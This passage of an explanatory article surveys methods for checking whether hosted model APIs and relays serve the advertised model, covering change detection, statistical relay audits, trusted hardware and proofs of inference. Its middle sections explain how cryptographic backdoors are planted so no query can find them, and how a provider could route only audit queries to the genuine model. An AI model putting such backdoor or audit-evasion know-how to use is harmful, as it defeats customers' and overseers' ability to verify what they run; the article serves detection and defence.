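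Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a company that relies on ten endpoints should expect eight or nine suspected changes a year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Each host decides which version of a model to run and how to run it, so the hosted model can change even though the published weights don't.

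### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

For the 77% of endpoints that don't return log-probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only text. Le Merrer and Trédan, who also worked on B3IT, had used inputs near an image classifier's decision boundary in TamperNN. B3IT applies the same idea to language models by using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

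Suppose the scores (logits) of "yes" and "no" are 2.00 and 1.99, and every other token has a negligible chance. With a gap d between the scores and a temperature T, the model answers "yes" with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

A small change to the weights then raises the score of "no" by 0.02, so the gap goes from 0.01 to −0.01. The last row of the table shows how many answers the customer needs from each period for an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

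| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" before the change | 50.2% | 73.1% |
| Chance of "yes" after the change | 49.8% | 26.9% |
| Answers needed from each period | about 157,000 | 15 |

A temperature of 0.01 multiplies the gap between the scores by 100 before the model turns them into probabilities, so a tiny shift becomes a large one. But this helps only near a tie. If "yes" had led by 1 instead of 0.01, the model would have answered "yes" practically every time, before and after the change.

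For two tokens and a small change δ in the gap, the ratio of signal to noise in one answer (squared) is

(δ/T)² × p(1 − p).

When two tokens are exactly tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tied tokens and call it a phase transition.

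Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts that behaved like ties, although exact ties should almost never happen because the scores could be any real numbers. They attribute this to the limited precision of the calculations and to rounding noise on servers, which makes a near-tie visible at temperature 0. If a provider used fully deterministic software, the customer would have to raise the temperature slightly to see both answers.

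A customer can find such prompts without knowing the model's weights. They send many random one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, both will appear within three tries 75% of the time. If 1% of prompts are nearly tied, the search takes about 400 requests for each one it finds. In tests on nine open models, 20,000 random prompts yielded between 105 and 1,182 usable ones.

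The customer then stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collects three new answers to each. In theory, any answer that appears in only one of the two sets indicates a change. With only three new answers, this rule would be unreliable, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two answers gives the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. Across five prompts, that would cause a false alarm in about three checks out of four.

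The experiments instead measured the total variation distance between the stored and new answers, averaged over the five prompts. When two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model scores 0.25 on average, because three answers rarely match a 50–50 split. A model that now always gives the same one of the two answers scores 0.5.

On TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much. At B3IT's price, it reached only 0.61. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. B3IT costs about the same per request as log-probability tracking, which costs $0.14 a year because it sends one request an hour instead of 15.

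Chauvin and colleagues then searched for nearly tied prompts on 131 commercial endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and including models that reason before they answer. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Prompts that were nearly tied on one model were hardly more likely than other prompts to be nearly tied on a different model, so the customer has to search again for each model.

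In a separate trial, B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, it began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a 14-billion-weight one. Two more changes, at other hosts, affected a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced a few days earlier. The confirmed Mistral change replaced the whole model, so it doesn't establish that B3IT catches tiny changes in commercial services.

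### Checking a relay against the official endpoint

A relay accepts a request for a named model, forwards it to another service and returns the answer. The customer usually can't see which model the relay contacted or whether it edited the request. The shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues audited are relays.

One way to check a relay is to ask it for random choices, because language models strongly favour certain answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found that when asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Qwen3-Max always said 42. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases a statistical test on such preferences. The auditor uses five questions, each with a short list of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor asks the official endpoint each question 1,000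 times and the relay 50 times.

For each question, Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares the number of times each endpoint gave each answer with the number expected if both had the same habits:

χ² = the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose the official endpoint picks "red" 500 times out of 1,000 and the relay picks it 35 times out of 50. "Red" makes up about 51% of the pooled answers, so the expected count for the relay is about 25.5 out of 50. The chi-squared statistic is 7.6, and the p-value is about 0.006.

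The Cauchy combination test then combines the five p-values. It averages tan[π(½ − p)] over the questions to get C, then converts C into a single p-value, ½ − arctan(C)/π. If the other four p-values are all 0.5, they contribute zero and the combined p-value is 0.029, low enough to raise the alarm at the 5% level. A plain average of the five would be 0.40, which would hide the evidence from the one informative question.

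The published algorithm needs a correction before anyone reuses it: the auditor should leave out any question to which both endpoints always give the same single answer. The algorithm sets such a question's p-value to 1, which makes its tangent minus infinity and cancels any evidence from the other four questions.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For the four claimed models they analysed in more detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit took 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Collecting the official answers, which is done once, cost another $0.06 to $0.96. But the test often flagged a relay that served the right model with an added instruction, such as to answer in lowercase. For DeepSeek Flash, it flagged each of four such mild instructions at least 99% of the time.

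Those tests used endpoints whose models the researchers already knew. The evidence about commercial relays comes from other audits. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The official model gives the same answer each time, even if it is wrong, while other models often give a different one. The test first measures how often the official endpoint's answers differ from its earlier ones, then flags the relay if its answers differ from them significantly more often.

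A model's recall of facts depends less on instructions and settings than its random choices do. When Fang and colleagues varied the instructions, temperature and supporting documents, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 trials, whereas Model Equality Testing raised 29. KBF's tolerance of such changes could also hide small changes to the weights, so it is better suited to finding a replaced model than a lightly modified one.

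KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the study. On one platform, answers sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official ones 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% between repeated tests of the official endpoint. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices. The cheaper version failed the test on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on one.

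In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked knowledge questions that the official models answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong. The test flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price and two of the ten that didn't. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is only suggestive. Wu and colleagues didn't choose the relays at random, so the figures don't give the failure rate of the whole market.

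A repeat of the test 11 to 18 days later, with fresh answers from the official endpoints, added or removed a flag for seven of 35 combinations of relay and model. Some relays may have changed what they served, and some results near the threshold may have shifted by chance. Either way, a customer shouldn't rely on a single audit for long.

A customer who can't reach an official endpoint can compare two providers of the same model. Bruckner did this for 34 pairs of providers on OpenRouter. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The providers in each of those ten pairs must be doing something differently, but the comparison doesn't show which one departs from the original.

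### Why the answers changed

An update, new serving software, different settings or tampering could trigger an alarm from any of these methods. Log-probability tracking isn't designed to distinguish these causes. Chauvin and colleagues argue that customers should be told about all such changes, because any of them can break an application or make research impossible to reproduce.

Some results help narrow down the cause of a change. On one monitored endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. That points to a change in how the software converts tokens to text, since new weights would have changed the probabilities. If the official endpoint and a relay change on the same day, the most likely cause is an update by the model's developer. If only the relay changes, the cause is probably the relay or its supplier.

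Token counts can help too. For identical requests, five of the relays that Wu and colleagues studied reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. These relays could be adding long hidden instructions, which could change the answers without any change to the weights, or they could be overreporting tokens to inflate their bills.

A service can pass an identity test and still be clearly worse than the original. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, although it scored poorly there on medical exam questions. The resellers may have run the right model with its reasoning switched off or its answers cut short, though the data can't confirm either explanation.

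The same change in a model's answers can also come from an accident or an attack. In 2025, three unwelcome changes to the hidden instructions of xAI's Grok reached users of the social network X. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update, but no customer could have told these causes apart from the answers. Asking the provider doesn't always settle the question. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

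## What can queries alone not establish?

Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still differ internally. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe an easy way to build such a pair by running three copies of a two-class network side by side and adding a final neuron that takes the majority vote. The new network gives the same answers as the original, but further training can't change it. Altering any single weight affects at most one of the three votes, so the training signal for every weight is zero. An owner who tested the hosted copy with queries would find nothing wrong until they tried to fine-tune it.

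That difference does not harm someone who only wants the answers. The more serious limit is that a verifier sees answers only for the inputs they send. A clean check therefore shows that two models are indistinguishable on those inputs, but they may still differ on others.

### Triggers too rare to hit

Suppose a tampered model differs from the original only on a set of trigger inputs, and each query has probability q of falling in that set. A checker then needs about 3/q independent queries for a 95% chance of hitting at least one trigger. That is 3,000 queries if one input in a thousand is a trigger, and three million if one in a million is.

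The attacker can make q as small as they like. In the simplest construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker divides the input's values into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. The backdoor activates only if the number of non-negative values in every group is odd or even, as that group's bit specifies. Any given input passes this test with probability 2⁻ⁿ. But the attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value in each group, and can use one more value to choose the model's answer.

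Any input chosen without knowledge of the secret has a 2⁻ⁿ probability of triggering the backdoor, however cleverly it is chosen. With n = 20, that is about one input in a million. With n = 64, a verifier sending a billion queries a second would need centuries to have a good chance of finding one. Sensitive inputs don't help either, because the trigger test runs beside the unchanged original network and doesn't move its decision boundaries.

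The high detection rates for backdoors in earlier sections don't show that queries can detect every backdoor. The attackers in those experiments retrained the network, which moved its decision boundaries in many places. The fingerprints didn't contain the trigger and detected only these side effects, so they would have missed a backdoor that had none.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

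Anyone who reads the network or sees enough triggered inputs can work out the attacker's secret bits. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the parity test with a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

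The backdoored model treats each input as three parts: w, the bulk of the input; y, one bit that encodes the answer the attacker wants; and σ, space for a signature. If h is the original model, with answers +1 and −1, the backdoored model computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

One common type of signature has 512 bits, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Writing y and the signature into the last bits of 513 of those values would change at most 0.3% of them, each by one brightness step. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank hires a contractor to train its loan model. The contractor could then sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval, such as a change to the last digits of the amount requested.

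"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an efficient algorithm with query access to both the original and the backdoored model has only a negligible chance of finding even one input on which they differ. The models differ only on inputs that contain a valid cryptographic signature, so finding such an input would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved this assumption, but most practical cryptography depends on it.

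The theorem applies even to a verifier who has a copy of the original model, because they can still only query the deployed one. If they could obtain the deployed model's file, they could compare it with the original and immediately see what was added.

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read every weight, but the attacker has to plant these by tampering with the random numbers used in training. A verifier with a clean original could still detect a swapped model by comparing the two files. But if a dishonest contractor built the backdoor into the owner's original, every fingerprint will match because the deployed model contains the same backdoor.

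How much this matters depends on who is suspected of tampering. An intruder who can only alter stored weights has to fit the signature test into the existing network, while a provider who controls the serving software can add it as a few lines of code in front of the model. The theorem doesn't rule out using queries to detect that a provider has compressed or fine-tuned a model, since those changes affect inputs that contain no signature.

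Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers a partial reply. Most attackers install a backdoor by mislabelling training examples. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by rerunning the attacker's training.

Kaneko tested whether a defender could recover a backdoor's trigger rule, using four language models and 10,000 triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem, the defender did no better than guessing, but neither did the attacker's own models on new inputs. So an attacker who trains the backdoor in through labeled examples can't make one that both works and resists recovery.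 This result doesn't cover signature backdoors, which the attacker builds directly into the model. The defender needs the model's weights and examples of the trigger, and an API customer usually has neither.

A customer may do better to disable a backdoor than to look for it. They can send several copies of each input with random noise added and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that after averaging, inputs that are close together get almost the same answer, so a small trigger has little effect. This works through an API and needs only a fixed number of queries per input. But it fails if the attacker can change the input by much more than the noise does, and stronger noise makes the answers less accurate.

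### When only some queries go to another model

A provider can choose a model separately for each query. If a substitute answers a random fraction ρ of the queries, a fingerprint with flip rate p reveals it with probability ρp. For an image classifier, this mostly means the verifier needs more queries. At a flip rate of 49.4%, a 95% chance of detection takes 5 queries if the substitute answers all of them and 60 if it answers a tenth.

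Sampled text is harder. The API's answers now follow the mixture

P_mixed = (1 − ρ) P_spec + ρ P_alt,

where P_spec belongs to the advertised model and P_alt to the substitute. The mixture differs from P_spec by only ρ times as much as the substitute does, and the discrepancy used in Model Equality Testing depends on the square of the difference. In the earlier example, one model answered "yes" 70% of the time and the other 50%, a discrepancy of 0.08. If the second model answers only a fifth of the queries, "yes" comes up 66% of the time and the discrepancy falls to 0.0032. The verifier then needs roughly 25 times as many answers.

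Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit versions of 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from the originals. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which was also its false-alarm rate, so it could not detect the substitution. For smaller models, the test usually did about as poorly even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

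Substitutes that are different models are easier to catch. When a tenth of 200 requests went to the substitute, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings, and its median chance was 99%. But in one setting, where the substitute was an older release of the advertised model running on the developer's own platform, it had practically no chance even with 400 requests. When another company hosted the same release, the method caught it 69% of the time with 200 requests, so the host's configuration can matter as much as the choice of substitute.

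These figures all assume that the provider picks at random which queries go to the substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* makes the same assumption when it also has the auditor estimate the fraction of queries sent there. Fang and colleagues warn that such an estimate may not represent all traffic if the routing depends on a query's content or on whether it looks like part of an audit. In the extreme case, the original model answers every checking query and the substitute answers the rest. The verifier then receives exactly what an honest provider would have sent, so no statistical test on those responses can detect the substitution.

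A provider can recognise sensitive fingerprints and so could answer them differently from ordinary queries. Checking with a customer's saved ordinary queries avoids this problem, but the result applies only to that customer, because the provider may have treated others differently.

### The model is only part of the service

The server behind a prediction API may resize a photograph before passing it to the classifier, add instructions to a prompt, block certain replies or send each request to one of several machines. Any of these can change the answers while the weights stay the same.

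A verifier that relies on queries alone can miss a change to the service or wrongly conclude that the model has changed. Fingerprints that never trigger a safety filter will still match after the provider removes it, because the original model is still in place. An update to the provider's image-resizing software may shift pixel values slightly and flip the results of several fingerprints near a decision boundary, even though the model hasn't changed.

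Innocent differences are common. *API-TAIL* set aside ten of 36 endpoints for two open models because they ran 4-bit weights, openly added their own instructions or ignored the temperature in the request. Cai and colleagues note that a provider might also send requests to another variant because the advertised one is overloaded. They count this as substitution if it is undisclosed, whatever the intent.

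Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked four language models and their 8-bit versions about their identity. The models gave at most their family and developer. They answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and an added instruction could make a model give another company's name.

How much of the service to check depends on what the verifier wants to know. An owner worried about stolen or corrupted weights wants to ignore a change of filter. A hospital that has validated a diagnostic service needs to know about any change that affects its results, so a test of the whole service is more useful to it than a guarantee about the weights.

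### Hardware that signs for what it runs

A trusted execution environment fixes the weakness of a plain file hash by having the chip, instead of the provider, do the measuring. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what is inside. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a version that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia graphics processors. The check, called attestation, works roughly as follows:

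1. When the protected machine starts, the processor measures the software it loads.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and the graphics processor signs a report of its own.
3. The customer verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the software they expect.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends their queries to the protected machine.

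Attestation measures the software present at launch, so it covers the model only if that software checks the hash of the weights before loading them. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected machine. Otherwise the provider could attest to one machine and answer queries from another.

With both in place, the guarantee covers every query sent over that connection, which removes the problem of partial substitution. It can also cover the filters and added instructions if they are part of the measured software.

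Confidential computing now slows a model only slightly with well-configured software. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran models on Nvidia's B200 processors with the protection on and off. It reduced tokens per second by 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software. The larger reduction was mainly because every command to the graphics processor crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In their simulation, generating one token took 181 commands, and the protection made this 2.4 times slower. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on the older H200 the slowdown shrinks as the server handles more and longer requests at once.

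The strength of the protection depends on the hardware generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H100 graphics processor doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other graphics processors, whereas the B100 generation encrypts both.

Asad and Grunseid tested only speed and assumed the security. The customer still has to trust the chip makers, and to trust that the signing keys stay secret from a provider that has the chips in its own building. The customer also needs to know what the measured software does, because software containing a signature backdoor would still receive a valid attestation.

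### Proofs for individual answers

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without listing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues propose such proofs in *zkGPT* as a safeguard against providers that run a smaller model to save money.

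The verifier can use random tests to check a large calculation without repeating it. For example, to check whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B, they can pick a random list of numbers r and see whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so that only remainders after division by p count, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems for language models use related random checks to cover every layer.

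Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that a proof for a 4,096-token text with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, took 92.5 seconds to produce on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. Across Solberg's tests, producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Checking it took 19 seconds on a single processor core.

The customer also gets a slightly different model, because Sable's proofs cover a version that uses only whole numbers, which rules out rounding differences. That version's most likely next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU and GSM8K, two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two points of the 16-bit ones.

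Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal them, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve system keeps the weights hidden. The table compares the two systems using Solberg's figures, so the figures for FlashProve come from a competitor.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
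| Largest model, in weights | 32 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Part of the reply covered | All of it, including the random sampling | One token by default, without sampling |

According to Solberg, FlashProve still accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, as a valid shorter reply. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial APIs that also keeps the weights hidden. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model of 400 billion weights, compared with 0.8 terabytes for the same model in 16-bit form.

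The provider could prove only a random sample of past answers, chosen by the customer. If a substitute model wrote a fraction ρ of the answers, and the committed model would have worded them differently, each proof request would expose the provider with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.1, a 95% chance of catching the substitution takes 29 proofs, which would cost less than two dollars at Sable's price for 4,096 tokens. This would work even for the 8-bit substitutes that Cai and colleagues couldn't detect, because a proof has to match the text exactly. The provider would have to serve the whole-number model and cooperate with the audit.

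A proof shows only that an answer came from the weights the provider committed to. Anyone can recompute the commitment for an open model from its published weights. If the model is closed, the customer learns that the same hidden weights produced each answer, but the provider could have committed to a cheaper model from the start. A filter that runs outside the proved calculation can still block or replace a reply, though the customer would then have no valid proof for the text they received.

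A proof also does not show that the model is any good. Zhu, Ye and colleagues make this objection in *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information* and propose that a trusted auditor estimate a model's accuracy from the outputs of its inner layers. That requires the provider to reveal those outputs. A customer who has only the final answers must still judge quality by testing the service on questions whose answers they know.
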